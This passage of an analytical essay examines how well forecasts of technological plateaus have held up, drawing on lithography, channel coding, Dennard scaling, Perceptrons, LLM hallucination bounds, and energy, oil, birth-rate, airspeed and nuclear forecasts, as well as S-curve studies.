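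Other predicted end dates also proved too early. Writing in a trade magazine, Resor recalls a plan to use optical lithography for features down to 0.13 µm and a new method from 0.10 µm. The plan "didn't last long", and the industry turned to shorter ultraviolet wavelengths, larger lenses and further ways to sharpen the image. According to SemiWiki, the case for X-ray lithography rested largely on the belief that optics could not get below 0.25 µm, but chip makers took optics to the 14-nanometre generation (0.014 µm). That comparison somewhat overstates the progress, because recent chip generations are named for sizes smaller than the lines the machines print.

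The plan that Resor describes included extreme-ultraviolet light among the candidates for 0.10 µm. Machines that use it entered volume production only around 2019, for much finer chips. Their wavelength is 13.5 nanometres, less than a tenth of the wavelength used by the machines before them, so the experts of the 1970s were right that a shorter wavelength would eventually be needed. Glass absorbs this light, so the machines have to focus it with mirrors. In the first production models, the mirrors have a numerical aperture of 0.33, about twice what once seemed practical. The Rayleigh criterion still applies, and whether these machines continue optical lithography or replace it depends on how one defines the technique.

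The rival methods also had hidden constraints, though they looked superior by the measure everybody was watching. Pease notes that researchers using electron beams had already produced a 10-nanometre feature by 1963. But a beam that narrow draws slowly, and SemiWiki reports that the method became less competitive as features shrank. X-ray machines needed masks the same size as the finished pattern, whereas optical machines could use a mask five times larger and shrink its image. Designers of the first X-ray machines aimed for features of 1 to 1.5 µm, but by 1994 they had to reach about 0.1 µm to compete. Sufficiently accurate and robust masks proved surprisingly hard to make at that scale.

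Lithography is a single case, and Henderson chose it because the technique had lasted unexpectedly long, so we cannot use it to estimate how often experts are right about a limit. But it shows how hard it would be to notice if they were right by luck. Henderson observes that if X-ray machines had taken over on schedule, historians could have explained the change as a simple consequence of the Rayleigh criterion.

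### Who stays, who gets funding and what goes unpublished

Forecasters often ask the people in a field how far its technique will go, but those people are not a random sample of everyone who has tried it. Suppose 50 of 100 researchers think their technique is nearly exhausted and the other 50 are optimistic about it. If 20% of the doubters and 5% of the optimists leave each year and nobody joins, optimists make up 70% of the group after five years, although no one has changed their mind. Those who remain may also commit the first-step fallacy of assuming that an early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal.

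Employers also influence which inventors stay with a technique. In the American Heritage interview, Hughes distinguishes conservative inventors, who correct the reverse salients (lagging parts) of an existing system, from radical inventors, who develop new systems. Large companies tend to favour conservative inventors. Hughes had a friend, a major inventor, whose employer encouraged him to leave and even paid for him to set up his own workshop. General Electric made an exception for the engineer Charles Steinmetz in the 1890s, but gave him a small unit outside its normal management. If this pattern is common, a company's specialists will know much more about how to fix the next problem with their technique than about what could replace it. Hughes gives only examples, so the strength of the effect is unclear.

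When people widely believe that a technique is near its limit, funding can move to a rival and progress on the older technique can slow. According to Henderson, IBM alone invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography, a rival to optical lithography. Optical lithography kept improving because other companies continued to pay for better lenses. If they had all stopped, the mistaken predictions of its limit would have seemed correct.

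Unpublished failures make the record even harder to interpret. If ten teams try to remove a constraint and fail, they usually gain little by reporting it. An outsider then finds no reports, just as they would if nobody had tried. A constraint that remains after many good attempts to remove it is much more likely to be a real limit than one that nobody has tried to remove, but only insiders can tell the two apart, and each team may know only about its own attempts.

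### Do insiders see the limit and keep quiet?

Insiders may in fact see limits early but have no reason to announce them. A company that raises money on the promise of further progress would hurt itself by admitting that returns are falling. An employee who said so publicly might lose their job or see their shares lose value. This possibility is hard to dismiss for AI because companies control most of the relevant evidence.

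In lithography, however, the experts announced limits too early. In 1982, when optical machines still had decades ahead of them, trade magazines published articles with titles such as "X-Ray Lithography: Optical's Heir". IBM's spending on X-ray lithography suggests that at least some people sincerely expected it to replace optical, although a company can also fund a rival technique as insurance. The lens designers at Nikon and Canon may have been the best-informed insiders, and if they kept a secret, it was that lenses could still improve a great deal. Insiders may therefore keep quiet about a technique's remaining potential as well as its limits.

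The case doesn't fully refute the objection. Supporters of X-rays and electron beams stood to gain from declaring optics finished, so a supposed limit was easy to publicize. When every large company depends on the same technique, perhaps nobody in the industry has a similar motive. Insiders in one field could therefore be honestly mistaken about a limit, while insiders in another know about it and keep quiet.

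Dated private forecasts would be the best test of whether insiders conceal a technique's limits or fail to see them. If insiders conceal the limits, the forecasts in their internal memos should be more pessimistic than their public statements, and more accurate. If they don't see the limits, their private forecasts should be about as wrong as their public ones. Researchers would need forecasts for techniques that kept improving as well as for those that stalled, because pessimistic memos from failed projects alone would make insiders look better at forecasting than they were.

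Budgets and careers could provide weaker evidence. Companies that were concealing a limit would move money and senior researchers to a successor before performance visibly slowed, while companies that didn't know about the limit would move them afterwards. But a company might pay for a successor only as a precaution, as IBM did. It could also point to concealment if former employees who no longer have a financial interest forecast better than their former colleagues do in public. But people who doubt a technique are more likely to leave, so their pessimism alone would prove little.

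Access to AI companies' internal data would allow a more direct check. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss what outsiders could learn from usage logs, staff surveys and controlled trials of how much AI speeds up employees' work. Their main question is whether AI could affect the rest of the world suddenly, and Narayanan says that signs of companies rapidly handing broad responsibilities to AI would substantially change his views. The same records, kept over several years and combined with research budgets, could show whether each gain cost more than the last and whether managers knew it. Cotra doubts that outsiders will get such access.

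## When can a limit be calculated in advance?

Physics or mathematics sometimes lets people calculate a limit long before anyone comes near it. A forecaster who knows such a limit depends less on growth curves and on what insiders notice or admit. But lithography experts also had a correct formula, and they still predicted a limit that was much too low because they used current values in it. A calculated limit is more useful when it depends mostly on theory and little on engineering. By this standard, communications engineers have had the most useful limits, chip designers somewhat less useful ones, and AI researchers the least useful.

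### A bound that nobody knew how to reach

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon calculated how fast a noisy channel, such as a radio link, can carry data reliably. Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, describe how engineers spent the next half-century approaching his limit:

rate < W × log₂(1 + S/N)

W is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies the channel carries, in hertz. S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. The formula applies to noise that is random and equally strong at all frequencies. On a telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,400 hertz and a signal 2,000 times as strong as the noise, the limit is about 37,000 bits per second. Doubling the signal power would add only about 3,400 bits per second.

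The limit holds for every possible code, meaning every way of adding redundant symbols so that the receiver can correct errors. Shannon also proved that some codes come as close to the limit as anyone likes, and that a long code chosen at random will almost certainly be one of them. But the obvious way to decode the received signal is to compare it with every possible message, and there are about 10³⁰ possible messages of only 100 bits. Engineers therefore knew the limit, but not whether any practical code could get close to it.

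Some coding theorists thought by 1971 that their field was finished. At a workshop in Florida that April, the coding theorist Ned Weldon gave a talk that became famous as the "coding is dead" talk. No written record of it seems to have survived, and the story rests on a column that a participant wrote about 20 years later. According to the column, Weldon argued that coding theorists had been isolated from reality for too long.

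Shannon's formula already showed that there was room for improvement. Engineers measure the gap to the limit in decibels (dB), where 3 dB is about a factor of two in signal power and 10 dB is a factor of ten. At one error per 100,000 bits, a perfect code could save at most about 11.2 dB, or a factor of 13, compared with sending the bits without a code. A design from the late 1960s was expected to save roughly 6 dB, a factor of four. The remaining factor of about three would have been very useful to anyone running a spacecraft.

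Costello and Forney suggest Weldon really meant that algebraic coding, the dominant approach, had reached diminishing returns. Algebraic theorists looked for codes in which any two messages differ in as many symbols as possible. Their decoders usually rounded each received symbol to a 0 or a 1 before correcting errors, which discarded information about how reliable each symbol was. This rounding alone loses 2 to 3 dB. During the discussion, another participant, Irwin Jacobs, held up an integrated circuit as the future of coding. He was right as well, since electronics became about a million times faster over the next 35 years, which made much more elaborate decoding practical.

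In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, which came within 0.7 dB of the limit. A turbo encoder sends the data with two sets of check symbols, one of which it calculates after scrambling the order of the data. Two decoders then take turns estimating how likely each bit is to be a 1. Each passes on only information the other does not already have, so the estimates improve with each round. Many coding researchers assumed that the inventors had made a 3 dB error, but other laboratories confirmed the result within a year. Turbo codes do rather poorly on the measure the algebraic theorists used, which is the smallest difference between messages.

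| Date | Code | Distance from the limit | Signal power, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 7.8 dB | 6.0 |
| 1970s | NASA standard for deep space | 2.5 dB | 1.8 |
| 1993 | Turbo code | 0.7 dB | 1.17 |
| 2001 | Low-density parity-check code | 0.04 dB | 1.01 |

Each distance in the table is measured from the Shannon limit at that code's own data rate. The 2001 result comes from a simulation with blocks of ten million symbols, far longer than most applications can use. The calculated distance for an idealized code of the same kind, with unlimited block length, is 0.0045 dB.

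Robert Gallager had invented low-density parity-check codes by the early 1960s. People ignored them at first because they were too complex for the electronics of the time. Costello and Forney find it harder to explain why the neglect lasted until the mid-1990s, when outsiders from computer science and physics rediscovered the codes. Berrou, a professor of circuit design, was also an outsider.

The limit was much more useful to forecasters towards the end than in the middle. In 1971 they could have calculated a maximum for future savings, but they could not have used Shannon's theorem to predict that the next large step was 22 years away. After 2001 they could say with near certainty that no new code would save more than about 1% of signal power on this kind of channel, and few technologies have a plateau that is so easy to predict.

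### A weakness that engineers knew about

In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink transistors, the electronic switches in computer chips. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to C × V², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, which depends on the transistor's size. If engineers reduce every dimension and the voltage by a factor of 1.4, the energy falls by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7. Twice as many transistors then fit on the same area and each can switch 1.4 times as fast, which would raise the heat by about the same factor of 2.7. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explain in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that heat per unit area should therefore stay constant in theory, which meant chips could get faster every few years without getting hotter.

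The next table shows what happens in one generation if the voltage stops falling but clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes per second) keeps rising.

| Quantity | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per switching event | × 0.36 | × 0.71 |
| Heat per unit area | × 1 | × 2 |

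At a constant voltage, heat doubles with every generation. Even if clock speeds stayed the same, heat would rise by 40% per generation.

Leakage limited how far the supply voltage could fall. A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage, and engineers have to lower this threshold along with the supply voltage to keep the transistor fast. Below the threshold, a small current still leaks through. This current depends on the thermal energy of the electrons, which doesn't shrink with the transistor. In a typical transistor, lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt raises the leakage roughly tenfold. When the fastest Pentium 4 processors ran at 3.2 gigahertz (GHz), ACM Queue warned that supply voltages would have to stop falling or fall more slowly once leakage made up about half of a chip's power.

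Clock speeds stopped rising between about 2004 and 2006. In a September presentation, Keast (2006) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory showed that processor speed had stalled for the first time in 35 years. Supply voltages had fallen from 5 volts to 1, which by itself had cut power 25-fold, and he expected voltage to halve only once more over the next 15 years. In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) recalculated the scaling rules for a constant voltage.

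Dennard and his co-authors had already noted in their 1974 paper that a transistor's behaviour below the threshold does not scale as desired, and they mentioned memory circuits as a particular concern. A 1995 paper by Bijan Davari, Dennard and Ghavam Shahidi treated the problem in more detail and concluded that it would remain manageable until 2004. That looks like an excellent forecast, but the date may partly reflect the fact that their guidelines ended in 2004.

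Industry roadmaps nevertheless kept projecting faster clocks. Until 2000, the semiconductor industry's joint roadmap assumed that clock speed would double with every chip generation. The 2001 edition explained why this could not continue and discussed leakage at length, but the 2005 edition still projected growth of about 17% a year until 2022. The 2007 edition was the first to include the total power a chip can use among its reasons for slower growth, and it cut the rate to about 8%. Between 2007 and 2022, growth of 17% a year would have multiplied clock speeds by more than ten, and 8% a year by about three. The roadmap assumed a clock speed of 4.7 GHz for 2007, and the fastest desktop processors still ran below 6 GHz in 2022.

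In *Gigascale Integration* (October 2004), Borkar of Intel presented a goal of a trillion instructions per second by 2010. This goal did not depend on clock speed alone, because several processors working side by side can also execute more instructions per second.

The industry's roadmap figures were partly targets, and the editors marked those for which nobody had a solution yet, so the industry did not simply overlook the limit. Engineers also had some reason to expect a solution. They faced a related problem at the same time, because the insulating layer inside the transistor was becoming so thin that current leaked through it too. They began working on other insulating materials in the mid-1990s, and Intel began selling chips with a new one in 2007. Engineers' calculations showed that both kinds of leakage were coming, but not which kind they would solve. They found a good remedy only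 for the leakage through the insulating layer.

The limit also applied to clock speed, a narrower measure than many people had in mind. Transistors kept shrinking, and chip makers used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip. Someone who correctly predicted that clock speeds would stop rising would have been wrong to conclude that computing would stop improving.

### What *Perceptrons* proved and what it only suggested

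People can also misjudge a technique by applying a true theorem to systems that the theorem does not cover. The best-known example in AI comes from *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. A perceptron is an early kind of neural network. In their version, fixed detectors each respond to part of an image, and the perceptron answers "yes" if the weighted sum of their outputs exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts only the weights in this sum, so the perceptron has a single layer that learns.

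The simplest case already shows the difficulty. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, this requires:

- w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ, because either input alone should give "yes"
- θ ≥ 0, because no input should give "no"
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ, because both together should give "no"

Adding the two inequalities in the first line gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last line, so no choice of weights works, however long the training.

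Minsky and Papert proved much more general results. To tell whether the number of black points in an image is odd or even, at least one detector has to look at every point. To tell whether a figure is connected, the detectors have to look at more and more points as images get larger. No later discovery has overturned these results.

A second layer removes the difficulty in the two-input case. One intermediate unit responds when at least one input is 1, another responds when both are, and the output unit outputs "yes" when the first responds and the second does not. Researchers knew in 1969 that networks with more layers could handle such cases, but they lacked a widely known way to train the intermediate units.

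Minsky and Papert offered an unproven opinion about networks with many layers. They saw no reason to think that the perceptron's attractive features would carry over to them, and their intuitive judgment was that the extension would be "sterile". They labelled this as a judgment and called for research to confirm or reject it, but many readers seem to have treated it as part of what the theorems proved. The book helped to discourage American funding agencies from supporting neural networks, though some research continued. Backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error, became widely known in the 1980s. It made training several layers practical, and today's language models have dozens.

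### Impossibility arguments about language models

Researchers have recently made several similar attempts to prove limits on large language models (LLMs). In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) estimate that an LLM performs on the order of N² × d operations for an input of N tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by d numbers. They then present as a theorem that an LLM, or an agent built on one, will "unavoidably hallucinate" if a prompt of N tokens contains a task that takes on the order of n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N. They also count an answer that is right by accident as a hallucination.

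Their premise is sound, since nothing can complete a task in fewer steps than the task requires. But N² × d is their estimate for a single output token, and they note that the model does a new calculation for each one. One of their example tasks is to list every string of length k that can be formed from a set of tokens. With two tokens and k = 10, the list has 1,024 strings, so the model does well over a thousand of these calculations to write it. For large k, the list is too long for any computer to write.

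Multiplying two square matrices (tables of numbers) does not exceed the bound if the prompt contains the matrices. Two 100-by-100 matrices take up at least 20,000 tokens, and 20,000² is 400 million, even before multiplying by d. The standard method needs only 100³, or one million, multiplications. The theorem therefore does not rule out an LLM multiplying the matrices correctly, though this does not show that it would.

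Sikka and Sikka's bound also can't establish that a model will fail on a prompt of a particular size, because it describes how the number of operations grows for very large inputs and ignores constant factors. They measured about 109 billion operations when a small model processed a 17-token prompt. A task that takes n³ steps needs only 4,096 steps when n = 16.

A model that must answer immediately, in a single token, is still limited. It can perform only a fixed amount of computation for a prompt of a given length, so it cannot reliably solve problems that need more. A forecaster needs to know how much of this limit remains when the model can do more than answer immediately.

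**Longer reasoning.** Each token that a reasoning model writes before its answer adds another round of computation. Sikka and Sikka don't believe that this removes the limit, but they offer their view as an intuition and leave a rigorous analysis to later work. Their first reason is that each step is still subject to the same limit and may itself be too hard. This objection is weak when a task can be split into easy steps, which is how ordinary computers solve hard problems with very simple operations. Their second reason, that models can write far too few tokens for many complex tasks, is stronger, but it concerns how much computation developers are willing to pay for, which can change.

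Sikka and Sikka concede that several LLMs working together can "obviously achieve higher abilities" than one. An agent usually calls a model many times and keeps intermediate results, so this concession is hard to reconcile with a theorem that covers agents.

An LLM that can write and run a program doesn't have to do the computation itself. Sikka and Sikka point out that, without shortcuts, checking whether a route through 20 cities is the shortest would mean comparing about 10¹⁷ routes. A well-known algorithm that reuses the best partial routes needs only about 400 million steps, which an ordinary computer can perform in seconds. The LLM may choose the wrong algorithm or make errors in writing it, but the theorem doesn't address those failures. For problems too large for any program, the limit applies equally to human experts using computers.

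Vishal Sikka seems to accept most of this. He told Wired that the limitation belongs to "a pure LLM" and that components built around it can overcome it, according to Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. The paper had not been peer reviewed when Landymore wrote about it. Landymore's headline leaves out the restriction to pure LLMs, as does that of a Polish article, Geekweek's *AI zderzy się ze ścianą. Udowodnili, że nie może rosnąć w nieskończoność* (AI will hit a wall. Researchers have proved it can't grow forever).

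Other arguments concern error rates. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argue that LLMs cannot entirely avoid hallucinating. They note that their result does not explain errors on problems within a model's computational reach, and that it assumes every question has one fixed correct answer. It also leaves open how often the errors occur. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that some errors will always remain but holds that they can become extremely rare. According to Landymore, researchers at OpenAI add that a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. Whether developers will make errors rare enough for a given job is an engineering question that neither side has so far settled with a proof.

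### What a bound assumes about the rest of the system

Even Shannon's limit applies only to a particular channel. For several decades, engineers could treat an ordinary telephone line as a channel with a fixed bandwidth and a fixed level of random noise. Costello and Forney recount how modem designers worked towards the limit of that channel until the 1994 standard, called the "ultimate modem standard", which carried 28,800 bits per second and later 33,600. Four years later, a new standard let users send data directly over the telephone network's digital lines at 56,000 or 64,000 bits per second. Telephone companies had meanwhile built a different channel to which the old limit did not apply, so the designers had not broken Shannon's limit.

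A bound is only as firm as its assumptions about the rest of the system. Some assumptions are very safe. Electrons in a warm chip will always have thermal energy, so engineers who want to escape that constraint have to cool the chip or build a different kind of switch. Other assumptions are choices that someone can reverse within months, such as whether a model may use a calculator. Before using a bound, a forecaster should list its assumptions and estimate how likely each is to change before the forecast's date. The same check applies to constants that researchers fit to data without any proof, such as the irreducible loss in neural scaling laws.

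## How have forecasts of levelling off turned out for other technologies?

Most forecasters have relied on past growth, some knowledge of the field and a guess about how long growth could continue, because they had no theorem from which to work out where it would end. Some have predicted levelling off far too early, and others far too late. Many of the best-known cases come from energy because agencies publish dated numbers that anyone can check later.

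### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes long-range scenarios every year in its World Energy Outlook. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra charted the solar figures from successive editions against the capacity actually added worldwide. Green Car Reports' *Soaring growth of solar power demonstrated in one chart* (2017) describes an early version of the chart, with data from 2002 on. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* explains the pattern, which hardly varied. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then assumed that yearly additions would stay near that level.

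In the International Energy Agency's (IEA) main 2018 scenario, yearly additions of solar capacity fell to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added 605 GW in 2025, by the IEA's count (pv magazine, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*, 2026).

The IEA has long replied that these scenarios are not forecasts. They work out what would happen if governments carried out the policies they had announced, and governments later adopted many more. That is a fair defence of the World Energy Outlook, but the agency's shorter-range reports, which it does call forecasts, were also too low. Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed* shows that after the world added a record 153 GW of renewable capacity in 2015, the IEA forecast additions of 148 GW for 2016, 134 GW for 2017 and 131 GW for 2018. Actual additions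 were about 165 GW in 2016 and about 180 GW in each of the next two years. In 2021 the agency raised its wind and solar forecast by 25% only six months after publishing it, as Evans reported in *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021).

A study of every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022, summarized by pv magazine, found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those of solar growth were largely too low. Energy demand changes slowly, so assuming that next year will resemble this one causes little error. Annual solar additions grew from about 50 GW in 2015 to 605 GW in 2025, or 28% a year on average. At that rate, a forecast that annual additions will stay the same is too low by a factor of 3.4 after five years.

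Solar deployment does not grow at the same rate every year, although Astral Codex Ten claims it does when using the solar forecasts as a warning against calling plateaus. The industry body SolarPower Europe, which counts somewhat more capacity than the IEA, found growth of 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). It now expects additions to fall by 8% in 2026, the first decline in over two decades, mainly because China has changed its policies, as pv Europe reports in *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW*. The research firm BloombergNEF also expects a fall, according to Solarbe Global's *Global Annual Solar PV Installations May Experience First Decline in Two Decades*.

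The IEA's latest forecast, from November 2026, is for about 3,600 GW of new solar capacity between 2026 and 2031 (Solarserver, *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt*, 2026). That is 600 GW a year, again the level of the year before. The forecast may be right this time, but that would be poor evidence that the IEA had learned to predict plateaus, because anyone who forecasts one every year will be right when it arrives. SolarPower Europe expects the decline to be temporary, with growth resuming in 2027 (*Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025*, 2026).

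### Oil

In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast when oil production would peak. He assumed that cumulative production would follow an S-curve, levelling off at the total amount of oil that would ever be extracted. If the curve is logistic, yearly production peaks at the inflection point, when half of that total has been extracted.

For the United States, Hubbert based the total amount of oil that would ever be produced on geologists' estimates instead of extrapolating it from the production curve. A total of 150 billion barrels gave a predicted peak in about 1965, and 200 billion gave one in about 1970. Production did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and by 2008 it had fallen to about 5 million. Few forecasts of a turning point have been as accurate. Hubbert had evidence about the limit that didn't depend on the production curve, and his forecast was not very sensitive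 to errors in the total, since raising it by a third delayed the predicted peak by only five years.

Then companies learned to combine horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid, to extract oil from shale that earlier wells could not drain. American production passed its 1970 peak in 2018 and averaged more than 13 million barrels a day in 2024. The country has extracted well over 200 billion barrels, more than Hubbert's higher estimate of the total it would ever produce. His forecast held for almost half a century for the drilling techniques he knew, but it was wrong about American oil production as a whole.

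Hubbert's world forecast failed sooner. Sandberg and colleagues report that he expected a global peak between 1985 and 2000, and that later authors kept predicting an imminent peak while production rose. In 2000 the world produced about 25 billion barrels of crude oil, twice the maximum on Hubbert's 1956 curve. Sandberg and colleagues point out that these forecasters had plenty of data and a sound premise, that the amount of oil in the ground is finite.

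Some narrower forecasts did better. In 1998 the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère predicted that production of conventional oil, which excludes sources such as shale and tar sands, would start to decline before 2010. In 2010 the IEA concluded that conventional crude had probably peaked in 2006. But the 1998 prediction would have badly misled anyone who applied it to all oil.

### Birth rates

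The same kind of error occurred outside technology, in the United Nations fertility projections that Astral Codex Ten cites. The error was large for South Korea, where the UN's central projection of 2017 had women averaging about 1.3 children between 2015 and 2020, and slightly more after that. The rate fell from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.84 in 2020 and 0.72 in 2023, then rose slightly to 0.75 in 2024. For several years before 2010, the UN had assumed that every country would eventually settle at 1.85 children per woman, so its projection for any country below that level had to flatten or rise, whatever the country's recent data looked like.

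The UN has also erred in the other direction. In 2012 it raised its projection of world population, partly because birth rates in several African countries had fallen less than it expected. Astral Codex Ten's essay, which collects examples of people who predicted too early that growth would level off, does not include this case.

### The airspeed record

The airspeed record is the usual example of a trend that did stop. It stood at 976 km/h in 1945 and 3,332 km/h in 1965. Someone who expected the same proportional gain over the next 20 years would have forecast about 11,400 km/h for 1985. Instead, a US Air Force crew set a record of 3,529.6 km/h in a Lockheed SR-71 reconnaissance plane on 28 July 1976, and no one has broken it since.

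Astral Codex Ten attributes this last stage to ramjets, which is only partly right. A turbojet compresses the incoming air with spinning blades, while a ramjet relies on the aircraft's speed instead. The SR-71 had turbojets, but at high speed some of the air bypassed most of the compressor and went straight to the afterburner, so the engine worked partly like a ramjet. No pure ramjet aircraft has held the record.

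Heat explains why this engine could not go much faster. Air that an aircraft brings to rest warms up according to

T₀ = T(1 + M²/5)

where T is the temperature of the outside air in kelvin, T₀ the temperature after stopping and M the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At the SR-71's altitude the outside air is at about −56°C. The formula gives 117°C at twice the speed of sound, about 420°C at 3.3 times and over 1,000°C at five times. The SR-71's compressor could take air at up to 427°C, which corresponds to a speed of about 3.3, almost exactly that of the record flight. An engineer could have calculated this limit beforehand, given the materials in the compressor.

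The record is only for crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines that take off under their own power. Other aircraft have flown much faster. The rocket-powered X-15, which a bomber carried up and released, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. NASA's uncrewed X-43A, whose engine burns its fuel in a supersonic stream of air, flew at almost ten times the speed of sound for about ten seconds in 2004.

Physics limited the turbojet's speed, but cost better explains why crewed aircraft have not become faster in the 50 years since. The two causes overlap, because heat adds to the cost of faster aircraft, which need rarer materials and more fuel. Still, engineers had at least two ways of going faster, and no customer wanted to pay for a crewed aircraft that used them. The Air Force retired the SR-71 in 1990, briefly brought it back, and retired it for good in 1998, largely because it was expensive to run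 and satellites could do much of its work. Airlines made a similar choice. In the 1960s the US aviation authority expected a market for 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, but only 14 Concordes ever entered airline service.

### Nuclear power

Forecasts of nuclear capacity were even further off. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have about 4,450 GW by 2000. The actual figure was about 350 GW, less than a twelfth of the forecast.

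In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that the country would have about 40 GW of nuclear capacity by 1980 and more than 700 GW by 2000. It had roughly 52 GW in 1980, so after 18 years the forecast looked too cautious, but in 2000 it had only 98 GW.

The growth of nuclear power slowed for economic and regulatory reasons, not because reactors had reached a physical limit. Electricity demand in the United States had grown by about 7% a year, but it grew far more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973. Construction costs rose at the same time. American reactors started between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to stricter rules for reactors still under construction.

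A forecaster probably couldn't have told nuclear power in 1975 from solar power today from their growth curves alone. World nuclear capacity roughly quadrupled between 1970 and 1975, growing about 32% a year. World solar capacity, according to pv Europe, has tripled in four years, also growing about 32% a year. But reactors were large, took many years to build and became more expensive, whereas factories make solar panels by the million and have made them much cheaper.

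### Foster's theory and Christensen's disk drives

All of these cases are famous because somebody found them useful in an argument. Management researchers have tried to avoid this selection bias by following whole industries. Much of their work responds to the consultant Richard Foster, whose 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* made S-curves popular with managers.

Foster plotted a technology's performance against the effort spent improving it, which gave an S-curve, and he considered the limit at the top inherent to the technology. In his account, a successor starts out worse than the old technology, overtakes it once and stays ahead. Established companies tend to miss this because they keep spending on the technology they know, which gives newcomers an advantage. Foster advised managers to estimate the limit of their current technology and switch before they got close to it.

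Clayton Christensen tested this advice against the history of the disk-drive industry in two 1992 papers. The first covered components, such as the heads that read and write data. Their performance did follow S-curves, but some companies got far more out of the same kind of component than others before their curves flattened. Companies that switched early to a new component gained no advantage over those that kept improving the old one, and newcomers did worse with new components than established companies did.

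Christensen suggested that Foster's account might have cause and effect reversed. A company that believes a component is near its limit moves its engineers to the successor, so the old component stops improving at that company. The levelling off then seems to confirm the forecast, even though the forecast caused it. Progress in lithography could have stopped in the same way if every company had believed the experts.

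The second paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), found that newcomers did have an advantage when the design of the whole drive changed. Manufacturers moved from large drives to smaller ones, which at first stored less and so looked worse on the usual measure. The smaller drives sold to makers of smaller computers, who cared about size, and improved until they were good enough for the older customers too. A forecaster looking only at storage capacity would have had no reason to expect this.

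Christensen studied only one industry, which was improving rapidly. His results show that a levelling off in one company's progress can be a poor guide to the limit of its technique, but they don't show how often this happens in other industries.

### Steps and long waits

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined more industries in 2005. They thought much of the earlier evidence for S-curves was circular, because researchers had identified new technologies by their performance and then used the same performance to draw the curves. Sood and Tellis instead defined a technology by the scientific principle it relies on, and tracked the best performance of 14 technologies from four markets.

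In the records, performance typically stayed the same for years, jumped, and stayed the same again, rather than following a single S-curve. The performance curves of rival technologies crossed more than once or not at all. In computer monitors, liquid-crystal displays overtook cathode-ray tubes in 1996, fell behind again, and took the lead for good in 2001. A manager who treated the first flat stretch as the end of an S-curve would often have given up on a technology that still had large gains ahead.

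Sood and Tellis later worked with two statisticians on a larger sample. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) covers 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded how well the best product on sale each year performed on one main measure, such as light per watt. Their model, Step And Wait, uses a technology's own history and the behaviour of the other technologies to estimate the size of the next improvement and the time until it comes.

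The estimated time between improvements was often long. Incandescent bulbs improved about once every 20 years, by about 12% each time. Optical storage, such as compact discs, improved about once every 11 years, by a factor of 3.6. Five years without progress would have been ordinary for either technology.

Sood and colleagues compared nine forecasting methods by hiding the last five years of each record, up to 2009, and forecasting them from the earlier years. The table gives the median error of four of the methods on a logarithmic scale, so 0.24 means a forecast was off by a factor of about 1.3, and 0.45 by a factor of about 1.6. In the last column, the methods could also use facts such as the technology's age and number of competitors.

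| Method | Error from past performance alone | Error with added facts |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| No change at all | 0.24 | – |
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |

When the methods used only past performance, the crude assumption that nothing would improve for five years was more accurate than both the exponential and the S-curve. This is some evidence that people who extend exponential trends expect too much. If a technology's performance never falls, a forecast of growth can be less accurate than a forecast of no change only by overshooting, so the exponential must have overshot for at least some of the 25 technologies. But the exponential did no worse than the S-curve once the methods could use the added facts.

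The same test also produced large errors in the other direction, for light-emitting diodes (LEDs). All eight methods that Sood and colleagues compared technology by technology had errors equivalent to a factor of three or more. These forecasts must have been too low, because LEDs had been improving by about 14% a year on average, and extending that trend for five years could not overshoot by so much. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of more than four.

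### Is either error more common?

Nobody seems to have counted how often people predict a plateau too early and how often too late. The famous cases can't show which mistake is more common, because the answer depends on who chooses them. A critic of premature plateau forecasts will pick solar power and South Korean birth rates, while a critic of technological hype will pick nuclear reactors and supersonic airliners.

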